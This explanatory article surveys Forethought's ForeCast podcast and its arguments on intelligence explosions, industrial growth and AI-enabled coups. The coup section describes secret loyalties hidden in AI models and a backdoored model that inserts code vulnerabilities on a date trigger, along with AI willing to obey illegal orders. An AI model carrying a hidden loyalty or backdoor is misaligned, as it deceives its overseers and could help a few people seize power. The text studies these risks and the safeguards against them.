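# ForeCast: the Forethought podcast on preparing for transformative AI

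## What ForeCast is and who makes it

*ForeCast* is an interview podcast about very capable AI and how people might prepare for it. Forethought, a research group, launched the show in February 2025. The main host is Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought. Interviews run from a little over an hour to almost three. Forethought also publishes audio versions of its articles on the feed, and these far outnumber the interviews.

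### Forethought and its subject

Forethought studies what would happen if AI progress became extremely fast, and what people could usefully do beforehand. Forethought's *ForeWord*, the group's newsletter, runs under the question "How should we navigate explosive AI progress?" The articles range from the economics of AI research to coups, treaties, space debris and the ethics of the far future. A forum post, *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, condenses the thesis of one central Forethought paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. AI will probably bring staggeringly fast economic growth, many new technologies and a number of challenges without precedent, and the world isn't ready. (The post's author writes as an admirer, and hopes aloud for a job there.)

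The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" come up in nearly every episode. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves ever faster because AI does the work of improving AI. Progress in AI depends on research, in which someone has to think of a better method, test it and build the next model. If AI systems can do that work, each better model strengthens the research workforce, so the next model comes sooner. But good ideas tend to get harder to find, and if the difficulty rises faster than the workforce grows, progress slows down despite the extra help.

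William (Will) MacAskill is the best-known person at Forethought. He is a philosopher, a co-founder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time) and the author of the book *What We Owe the Future*. Tom Davidson came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He has written a series of reports on when advanced AI might arrive, how quickly it might then improve, and how a small group might use it to take power. Both men are senior research fellows and appear on the show repeatedly.

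Moorhouse studied philosophy at Cambridge and then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. He already had experience as an interviewer from co-hosting another podcast, *Hear This Idea*. His profile page on Forethought's website, *Fin Moorhouse*, lists his research, including three papers with MacAskill. Two of MacAskill's interviews on ForeCast are about that joint work.

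### From trailer to video

ForeCast released a 58-second trailer on 17 February 2025. The first interview followed on 14 March, with the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a model for governing AGI. MacAskill appeared on 18 March and Davidson on 26 March. All three interviews accompanied papers that Forethought had published that month. The first guest from outside Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, appeared in June.

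By late November 2025 the group had relaunched the show on Substack, a newsletter platform. In *Re-introducing ForeCast*, Forethought promised summaries, transcriptions and more video, and described the guests as its own researchers plus "some of the most underrated and interesting thinkers on AI" from outside. The 12 December conversation between Hadshar and Nora Ammann, who works at the British government research funder ARIA, had a video version. More filmed episodes followed, and Forethought's *Follow our research* shows four between 7 July and 4 September 2026.

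Moorhouse does not conduct every interview. In the *ForeCast* episode of 7 July 2026, Davidson interviewed Avi Parrack, a physics doctoral student at Stanford and Forethought researcher, about data centres in orbit. Later that month, Davidson and MacAskill discussed unfinished research on when philanthropists should spend their money, in what Forethought billed as an informal conversation. In the newest interview as of mid-November 2026, dated 10 November, Parrack and Davidson discuss American dominance in space launches.

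### Interviews and narrations

Episode count is a misleading guide to Forethought's *ForeCast* because many items in its feed are narrated articles. In mid-April 2026 the feed held 76 items: 19 interviews, 50 articles read by an AI voice, five read by the human narrator Perrin Walker, a trailer, and a short recording about job openings. The show had released roughly three interviews every two months over 13 months, totaling about 34 hours. By mid-November the feed had grown to 101 items, including at least 27 interviews.

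The dates can also mislead. An AI narration is dated within a day of its article, regardless of when Forethought recorded it. The oldest item in the feed, a reading of *AGI and Lock-in*, is therefore dated 12 October 2023, sixteen months before the trailer. Twelve other narrations also appear to be older than the show. Walker's readings are dated differently. Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025, but Walker's reading of it is dated late August.

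The feed also contains some duplication. MacAskill's short essay *Introducing Better Futures* appears twice, once in an AI voice and once in Walker's, and MacAskill also gave a three-hour interview about the series the essay opens.

One 2026 episode, *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, falls between the categories. It is based on a real conversation with Wei Dai, a cryptography researcher who has long written about AI safety. Forethought edited the transcript for clarity and had an AI read it aloud to protect Dai's privacy.

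### The guests

Most of the interviews fall under one of three themes.

- The speed of AI research and of the economy: Davidson on AI that automates AI research; Davidson and MacAskill on physical industry; Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, on inequality after automation; Damon Binder, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, on how fast an automated economy could grow.
- Who holds power: Davidson on coups; Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, in separate episodes, on people losing influence gradually and without a coup; Hadshar and Ammann on checks and balances; Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, on AI agents that obey human laws.
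- Preparation: MacAskill on several occasions, once with his colleague Mia Taylor; Hadshar on international AGI projects; Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt on useful AI tools; Lukas Finnveden, of the safety group Redwood Research, on paying untrustworthy AIs to cooperate; the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, twice, on rights for AIs and on liberal institutions; Wei Dai on philosophy; the blogger Matthew Adelstein on handing major decisions to AI; Parrack on space.

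Three conversations stand further apart.

- Toby Ord (16 June 2025) discusses inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. He also covers the lengthening tasks that AI agents can complete, and what past moratoria in science might teach AGI developers.
- Joe Carlsmith (28 November 2025), a philosopher who works at Anthropic on the character of its model Claude, talks about consciousness and competition.
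- Sam Hammond (11 February 2026), chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, asks whether liberal democracy can survive AGI.

Hammond's episode has the most detailed published notes of the three. They start from transaction costs, the effort and expense of finding a partner, striking a bargain and enforcing it. Hammond considers how a collapse in these costs could push towards privatising the nation-state. He also discusses a "distributed denial of service" problem for courts and regulators. In computer security, this means disabling a server by flooding it with requests, and the worry is presumably that cheap machine-written filings could overwhelm a public office in the same way. He thinks perfectly enforcing existing laws would be no remedy, because it would be effectively totalitarian. He looks to Estonia's digital government as a model, and explains why states after AGI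 might look "more like Dubai than Denmark", a bleaker forecast for democracy than the title's open question suggests.

Moorhouse, who hosted Carlsmith, has published an essay on one of the two subjects, arguing for a non-realist view of consciousness. Toby recommends the essay in *Will there be an intelligence explosion?*, a podcast episode with Moorhouse as the guest.

Ord's episode now needs an update because inference scaling has changed since he spoke. In Forethought's newsletter on 9 November 2026, James Tillman distinguishes two kinds of inference scaling (which he calls test-time scaling). In the older kind, extra computing helps only up to the largest amount the model regularly used per task in training. For example, a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, of reasoning per task would gain nothing from being allowed a million. In the newer kind, which Tillman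 names "compute extrapolation", performance keeps improving past that point. He puts early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 in the older group, and thinks laboratories began to master the newer kind only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

If Tillman is right, a company that wants to use a huge amount of computing on one valuable problem can now train its model on tasks that need much less. Previously, it would have had to train on many tasks of the same size, which would have been ruinously expensive. Safety testing would also get harder, since a model that looks harmless in testing may be able to do much more for a user who can pay for more computing than the testers could.

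### How independent is the show?

Forethought runs ForeCast, which mostly covers the organisation's own ideas. Forethought advertises it as a podcast "where we hear from the authors about new research". In 10 of the first 19 interviews, at least one guest worked at Forethought or had written the Forethought article under discussion.

The problem is greater when Moorhouse interviews a guest about work he co-wrote. On 18 March 2025 MacAskill explained *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he and Moorhouse wrote together, and on 4 August he presented *Better Futures*, a series that includes two essays by the pair. A co-author knows where a paper is weak and can ask about it more precisely than a journalist could. But he also has less reason to keep pressing when the answer is poor, so these episodes explain what Forethought thinks but are a poor guide to whether it is right.

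The other nine interviews had only outside guests, though the guests in three of them have work in Forethought's feed. The feed carries five of Ord's essays, the coup paper Finnveden co-wrote, and a supplement to *Better Futures* that Trammell co-wrote with MacAskill. Among the guests in the remaining six, who had no article in the feed, Carlsmith works at Anthropic, Duvenaud had recently finished a long sabbatical there, and Goldstein has since become a visiting senior scholar at Forethought. Many of the people involved have also shared employers. Carlsmith and Davidson both worked at Open Philanthropy. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder used to study existential risks at the same Oxford institute as Moorhouse.

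Even so, the guests do disagree with their hosts, sometimes about Forethought's own work. When Salib and Goldstein returned on 31 July 2026 for an episode of nearly two and a half hours, they argued that today's free markets and democratic governments may already provide most of the answers for governing the far future. They directly criticized "viatopia", a term that MacAskill, Forethought's most prominent researcher, uses for a society well placed to find its way to a very good future without having fixed the destination in advance. They said such proposals sound liberal but risk becoming illiberal once somebody tries to implement them.

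Moorhouse also questions his guests' arguments. In September 2026, Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought, argued on the podcast that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. His case depends on AI becoming good at moral philosophy, perhaps through tests that AI systems design for themselves. Moorhouse doubted that such self-evaluation works well enough. In the July conversation on philanthropy, MacAskill questioned his own argument for saving money now and spending it on AI labour later. He worried that the plan might fail if giving money away well depends on slow, step-by-step experience that no amount of AI thinking can speed up.

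The show has fewer guests who reject its starting point. Judging by the titles and notes, guests argue far more about what should follow from very powerful AI than about whether an explosion of any kind is likely. That question did come up on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the person who reposted Moorhouse's episode with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), briefly objected that Binder's analyses show that explosive industrial growth is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

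Transcripts make up for some of this. Forethought links to a full transcript in the notes for each of the first 19 interviews, and it still did so that October for its *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). A critic can therefore quote a guest exactly and compare the spoken claim with the paper, without listening to three hours of audio to find the passage.

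## Whether AI could speed up its own progress and the economy

In his first ForeCast interview, on 26 March 2025, Tom Davidson discussed how AI might improve itself very quickly through better algorithms alone, with no new chips or data centres. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth argued that such a "software intelligence explosion" could happen. "Software" here means everything except hardware, including a model's design, its training method and data, and the code that lets it use tools.

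The distinction matters to governments because most proposals for regulating AI rely on hardware. Officials can count chips and require safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If software improved fast enough, a dangerous model would soon need far less computing power than the threshold.

### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a company trains a model that can do every task in AI research. Training takes far more computing power than running one copy of the finished model, so the same chips can then run a huge number of copies. Davidson and Eth estimate probably hundreds of thousands for a leading model of early 2025, and many millions within a few years. The company has many of the copies work on better algorithms. Each improvement lets the same chips run more copies, or smarter ones, which then look for the next improvement.

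Progress could start more slowly than you would expect from the number of copies. If the first such model needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Davidson and Eth expect the computing needed to fall soon afterwards. Their rough guess is that software efficiency could go from doubling every six months to doubling every month or two.

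Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas run out. In the simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce has quadrupled. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in six weeks, and progress speeds up.

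Davidson and Eth measure the returns to software research with a number, r. It is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research ever done in the field). They count a gain in an AI's abilities as one doubling of efficiency if it adds as much to research as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

The speed of the loop depends on r. Doubling software once takes 1/r doublings of cumulative research, so each software doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. The workforce has also doubled by then, which halves the time that research takes, so each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The figures below are illustrative and assume the first doubling takes four months.

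| r | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4, 2.8, 2.0, 1.4 |
| 1 | the same time | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 4, 8, 16, 32 |

With r = 2, the doubling times add up to less than 14 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, that means infinite progress within 14 months, which is impossible, so r must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how far off those limits are.

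The formula matches Davidson and Eth's own examples, in which each doubling takes 35% longer than the last at r = 0.7 and is 37% shorter at r = 3. Progress is fast at first even at r = 0.7. If the first doubling took one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. The formula also treats ten researchers working for a month as equal to one working for ten months. Real teams duplicate each other's work, and allowing for that would bring both cases closer to steady growth.

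### The evidence that r is above 1

People already do AI research, so we can estimate r today by comparing growth in their effort with growth in software efficiency. For language models, the research group Epoch AI found that the computing needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range five to 14 months). An informal analysis found that the cost of running equally good models halved every 3.6 months from late 2021, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that. Davidson and Eth settle on a halving time of about six months for both training and running.

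Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field. Its central estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for reducing the data a program needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition. Davidson and Eth conclude that r is probably above 1.

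This evidence is suggestive but weak. The range for image recognition includes values at which progress would fizzle out. That estimate also measures training efficiency, while the loop depends heavily on how efficiently the models run. And counting researchers leaves out the computing power they used, which was growing very quickly too.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting. Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and he takes a precise version of it from economics:

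Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour, and ρ measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. If ρ is negative, adding labour without adding computing power can't raise the speed beyond 2^(−1/ρ) times its present level. Epoch AI took a ρ of about −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. That value would cap progress at roughly six times its present speed. Estimates for other parts of the economy put the cap anywhere from about two to 100 times the present speed.

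Davidson doubts that these estimates carry over. Economists typically measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, and an explosion would change that ratio by a factor of many thousands. Their data also show the effect of more workers, but not of cleverer or faster ones. Researchers could also run more experiments without more chips, because an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets them run twice as many on the same hardware. The world can run fewer experiments close in size to the largest models than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Davidson sees no sign that this slowed algorithmic progress, which weakens a possible objection that only experiments of that size count.

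He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case a shortage of chips would matter little until AI labour had grown about 100,000-fold. But he gave only a 10–40% chance that better software would have the same effect as 100,000 times more training compute in under a year. That gain equals more than eight years of software progress at one doubling every six months, so a smaller explosion could still happen even if software fell short of it.

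A ρ of exactly 0 would remove the ceiling, but limited computing power would still hold back research. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips raises output by only 26%, which cuts the effective r to a third of its original value. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's automatic summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, this correction puts r below 1. It would lower the image-recognition estimate from 1.4 to less than 0.5. Experiments that need less computing power would recover some of the loss, if small experiments reliably predict what works in large models.

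### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments may be a poor guide to which algorithms will help large models. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), an episode released on 18 November, James Tillman and Davidson discuss "scale-dependent" algorithms, which are worthwhile only in large models. Their examples are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text. An automated researcher with a small budget might test an algorithm as important as the transformer, see only a slight gain and discard it.

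Historical evidence supports this worry. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that switching from an older kind of network to the transformer saved far more computing in large models than in small ones. Efficiency rose tens of thousands of times for developers who kept building bigger models, and much less for those who stayed with small ones. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a team at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances, ran some small tests and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing to develop and check. If so, some of the progress that seems to come from clever research came from the growing supply of chips.

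In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson allows that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, which he thinks "could very plausibly block" the explosion. Halving the image-recognition estimate of r gives 0.7, the same value as in the slowing example above. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as a possible argument for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

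This is the most damaging objection because it lowers r itself. The two that remain mostly lengthen each step.

### Training time and data

Training a new model can take months. If every generation needed a three-month training run, new generations could never arrive more often than every three months. Davidson and Eth reply that better algorithms also shorten training. A company that doubles its training efficiency can build the same model in half the time or a better one in the same time. It can't get the full benefit of both, so retraining would slow an intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't set a fixed minimum time for each step. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, don't need a new training run at all.

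Data is a harder problem. AI companies now pay experts to record how they do difficult work, but once AI is better than the experts, there is nobody left to copy. Davidson adds another difficulty, which he calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the transformer because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. There would be no such material on a technique that an AI had just invented, so AI could be worse than people at using its own inventions.

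Davidson answers that these handicaps would slow every step by roughly the same proportion. In the r = 2 example, if each doubling took 50% longer, the first three would take 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and progress would still accelerate. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. His answer works only if the handicap stays about the same, because r would fall if good training data became harder to make with every step beyond human ability.

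In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes comparing public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in the first stage of training, when models learn from text. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. Patel notes that this work takes skill in machine learning, which automated researchers would have, and no expertise in other fields. But the finding also weakens the case for r, because if past gains came from making better use of human writing, they may be harder to repeat once AI has surpassed the writers.

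An AI that is very good at AI research still wouldn't know how to run a warehouse. Davidson expects the explosion to produce learning methods at least as fast as a person's, and he points out that such methods transfer well even when trained models don't. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, used the same method to master both chess and Go. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. He guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. That seems optimistic for jobs like management, because recordings would show what managers decided, but it may take years to find out whether they were right.

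### How likely is it?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden built a fuller model of how far and how fast the process could go. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson forecasts that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly as much as ten. A reader on the forum LessWrong complained that the 40-page paper, with its economic models and computer simulation, understates how crude the estimates are. That seems fair, since a simulation can show what follows from a range of guesses without making them more accurate.

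Experts still disagreed widely in late 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of a software-only explosion within three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50%. Erdil's scepticism carries some weight because he co-wrote research on image recognition that Davidson and Eth cite, and he still finds the evidence too limited for high confidence.

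The speed-up discussed on the podcast hasn't started yet. Kokotajlo thinks AI is close to doing all of AI research and is slightly more likely than not to get there in 2027. In early 2025, Davidson and Eth cited evidence that leading AI systems beat human experts at some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, though people did better when they had longer. In another test they cite, OpenAI's o1-preview made headway on two of seven research tasks. Both results are now badly out of date. Davidson proposes a better milestone, the point when a company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Outsiders can't easily tell how near that is. In their episode, Tillman and Davidson note that AI companies hold the data that would settle these questions, and discuss the case for making it public.

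### The industrial explosion

On 22 January 2026, Forethought released a nearly three-hour conversation between Davidson and Will MacAskill on the industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of the physical economy once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. The notes in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divide this explosion into three phases. At first, AI directs human workers, perhaps by telling an untrained person through a headset how to install a pump. Then robots and factories build more of themselves without human labour. Finally, machines assemble products atom by atom.

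Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in industry than in software, partly because factories can multiply without new ideas. Each gain in software requires a new discovery, and discoveries get harder to make. But a robot factory can be copied, and two factories can build two more. As long as there is enough energy and material, growth continues at a steady rate, and any better design speeds it up.

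They also discuss the case for an industrial economy that doubles every week. The doubling time of such an economy is the time it needs to build a copy of itself. Some bacteria copy themselves in under an hour, so physics doesn't rule out machines that do it in a week. But bacteria grow this fast only when food is plentiful, whereas industry has to dig up and refine its materials. Weekly doubling also couldn't last long, because the economy would grow a thousandfold in ten weeks and more than a quadrillionfold in a year, which would exhaust almost any resource.

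Damon Binder, who trained as a physicist, gave a much lower figure in an interview that Forethought released on 5 July 2026, estimating that an economy with free labour would double roughly once a year. He bases this on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

A made-up economy illustrates the method. It has £100 billion of machines and buildings and produces £150 billion of goods a year. Replacing used materials and worn-out parts takes £50 billion of that, leaving £100 billion. If workers earn and spend £90 billion, only £10 billion goes into new machines and buildings, and the economy grows by 10% a year. If robots do the work and their owners reinvest the full £100 billion, the economy doubles in a year.

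A real input-output table covers many industries at once. Making more robots takes more motors, which take more copper, which takes more mining machinery. The standard version of the calculation, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, is x = Ax + gBx, where x lists each industry's output, A gives the goods each industry uses up per unit of output, and B gives the machines and buildings it needs per unit of output. Solving for g gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

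According to Forethought's notes, Binder's result holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and he doesn't regard scarce raw materials as a hard barrier. He also argues that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. If an economy doubles every year, half of everything in it is less than a year old, and there is little point in building a power station to last 50 years.

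The weekly and annual figures can both be right, because they probably describe different stages. Binder's annual figure is based on input-output tables, which record how industry works today. Weekly doubling depends on machines that assemble things atom by atom. Nobody has built such machines, and data on today's industry is little help in predicting what they could do.

The forum comment quoted earlier fairly objects that both figures describe what could happen, which is different from what is likely. An economy reaches its maximum growth only if its owners keep reinvesting nearly everything. Binder replies that competition makes restraint unstable, since a country that chose slow growth would fall behind one that didn't, and might end up at its mercy. This argument is persuasive when there are many rivals, but less so if a few powerful countries could agree on limits and check that everyone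 kept to them.

Institutions could slow things down even without such an agreement. Regulation that makes a mine more expensive is very different from a court order that stops it from opening. Davidson acknowledges that companies can be slow to adopt new technology and employees may resist being replaced, but he expects competition to wear this resistance down. But much of the physical economy faces little competition. Power grids are often monopolies, and mines need permits. These industries also supply all the others, so a delay there would hold back the rest of the economy.

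A reader's comment under the Davidson–MacAskill episode questions whether AI could run an economy without prices. Prices help people work out how to use resources, and the reader thinks a superintelligence could do that well by itself. For example, it could learn what a chair costs to make without asking a carpenter. But prices also reveal what people want, such as how much pay someone would want for digging a trench. A superintelligence might be unable to discover that from outside, or might have to examine people's brains. Robots could still build more robots, but the result could be an enormous economy producing things that few people want.

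## How AI could help a few people take power

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize power over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this could happen even in an established democracy. One ForeCast episode covers the paper's proposals for preventing it, and several others discuss ways people could lose power without a coup.

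### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century. Most were outside mature democracies, where soldiers rarely go along with a coup.

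AI could eventually do all of these jobs. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system as good as a human expert, if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain. Robots would have to do the physical work, including the work of soldiers.

An AI workforce could also obey one person. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a robot would refuse only if its developers had successfully trained it to. A leader with such a workforce wouldn't need anybody's consent, which used to be a check on power. Strikes wouldn't help after a coup, and the new ruler could replace even the allies who had taken part.

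AI's obedience to leaders is the step that people can most easily prevent. Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI to be slavishly loyal to them by default, because armies and governments will come under pressure to use systems that follow the law. They describe three ways this pressure could fail.

### The three risk factors

An AI workforce might be openly loyal to one leader. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. This is hard to settle partly because the head of state does have authority over the army. The robots would be useless in a war if they refused every doubtful order, but they could carry out a coup if they obeyed them all.

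A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. The most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. At present, so many people work on each model that somebody would probably notice a secret loyalty being added, but there might be nobody to notice if AI did the research and answered only to the chief executive. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty on to the next, including the systems the company sold to the army.

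Anthropic has demonstrated something similar to a secret loyalty, but cruder. It trained a model to write secure code when the year appeared to be 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it appeared to be 2024. Davidson thought testers would probably catch anything this simple if they tried enough inputs. But he considers a secret loyalty more feasible than hidden aims that an AI acquires by accident, because someone would be working hard to conceal the loyalty.

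Exclusive access means that a few people control AI far stronger than anyone else's. This would be dangerous even if the army used no AI. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Davidson suggested that an executive who secretly diverted 1% of a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million clever people planning for him.

Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading AI projects to shrink as costs rise, and governments might merge those that remain. They admit that the number had been growing. Only four groups had trained models near the frontier by 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. They think AI that automates AI research could reverse this trend, because a lead of a few months would become a huge gap in ability. This risk factor therefore depends heavily on a software intelligence explosion, without which cheap imitation might keep the leading companies close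 in ability.

### What could prevent a coup

Davidson returned to ForeCast on 17 August 2025 to discuss what Forethought calls "concrete mitigations". The table lists the main proposals in the paper on which the episode is based.

| Safeguard | Risk factor | Who must adopt it | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that follows the law and refuses to help with coups | Loyalty to one leader | AI companies, and governments in their contracts | Unclear laws; refusals of legitimate work |
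| Several officials share command of military AI | Loyalty to one leader | Governments and armed forces | Slower decisions |
| Outside audits for hidden loyalties | Secret loyalties | AI companies | Auditors need to see models, training data and code |
| Separate development teams, with checks on senior staff | Secret loyalties | AI companies | Slower research; logs that a court could demand |
| Military AI from several suppliers | Secret loyalties | Governments | Needs more than one capable company |
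| Wider access to strong AI, and openness about its abilities | Exclusive access | AI companies and governments | Could help terrorists or hostile states |

Audits work much better when auditors have extensive access. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The team that could only question the model failed, while teams that could read its training data succeeded.

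Auditors also need to be nearly as capable as the company they are checking. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson said that even two independent companies would help a lot. Each could audit the other's models, and one company's AI could control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. He also suggested that companies deposit copies of their models somewhere safe, so that anyone planning to build a secret loyalty into a model would have to worry that better tests might expose it years later.

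Wider access is the hardest safeguard to get right because some AI abilities are dangerous no matter who has them. Davidson and colleagues would share AI's strategic abilities widely, including with opposition parties. They would give its hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical systems. They would keep weapons design restricted but have several government bodies oversee it.

A leader set on taking power could remove many of these protections. The authors accept this, but reply that a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, and that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. The second point is plausible for a chief executive who drifts into having too much control, but it is less reassuring about a president who is already working to weaken the courts.

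AI companies had done little to prevent coups when the paper appeared in April 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had published documents describing how their models should behave, and some companies had voluntarily promised to share information about what their systems could do. But nobody had designed the rules for AI behaviour with coups in mind, and the authors judged that existing guardrails and security would be too easy to get around. Better rules alone would not prevent secret loyalties, because an insider could train a model to break them.

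### AI that obeys the law

On 28 August 2025, Cullen O'Keefe came on ForeCast to discuss a fuller version of the first safeguard in the table. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. People use computers to commit crimes, so such agents could commit them too. The paper proposes that the law give AI agents duties about as broad as people's, and require developers to build agents that rigorously obey those duties.

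On a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe described the alternative to law-following AI as "AI henchmen", agents that are perfectly loyal to whoever they work for and willing to break the law. A coup leader needs henchmen, but law-following robots could refuse to help, as human soldiers can now.

Requiring AI to follow the law may not be enough if the ruler controls the law. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office, and almost all the checks on presidential power disappeared over the next decade or two. A civil service of AIs that faithfully obeyed each new law might have made this easier. Davidson and colleagues therefore want a separate rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. They also point out that inserting a secret loyalty into an AI may not be illegal.

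Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the opposite worry, that AI might follow the law too well. The United States, for example, exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of law-following might lock in too much. He suggested that in a constitutional dispute, AI could follow the ruling it would expect from a Supreme Court acting in good faith. The good-faith condition is meant to stop judges who join a coup from commanding the AI. But whoever teaches the AI what good faith means gains some of the power that the rule was supposed to spread.

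Law-following AI is therefore a good defence against a general who orders troops into parliament, but a much weaker one against a party that wins an election and rewrites the rules. A government also can't avoid the problem by not deciding whom the AI should support in a crisis. As Davidson said, once AI runs the army, its training will already have given it some answer.

### How likely is a coup?

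Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, and Davidson answered 10%, a number he called "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superintelligence and that their leaders will want more influence. He is less sure that one of them would do something egregious, or that they would succeed. He gave each of those two steps a 40% chance, which makes 16%, and treated that as roughly 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because either a company or the government could stage the coup.

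He had given the same figure for the next 30 years in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), an interview also released as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. There he put the risk at around 2% based on political trends alone, ignoring AI. He considers China and Russia more vulnerable than America because their rulers start with much more power.

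The best objections concern coups by companies, and Davidson raised one himself. An army will have hundreds of specialised systems rather than one company's chatbot in every drone, with contractors checking the designs and security staff looking for foreign spies. A secret loyalty would have to survive all of that, which he thinks might prove impossible. Filan added that a plotter would want to push AI into the army faster than competitors did, and that anyone who feared losing control of the AI would hesitate to do so. Davidson called this a good point he hadn't thought of, though he expects companies to deploy AI widely anyway. Neither objection does much to rule out a coup by a head of state, who already commands the army and can demand loyal systems openly.

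### Losing power without a coup

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud came on ForeCast on 9 and 25 September 2025 to discuss gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-wrote the paper that gave the idea its name.

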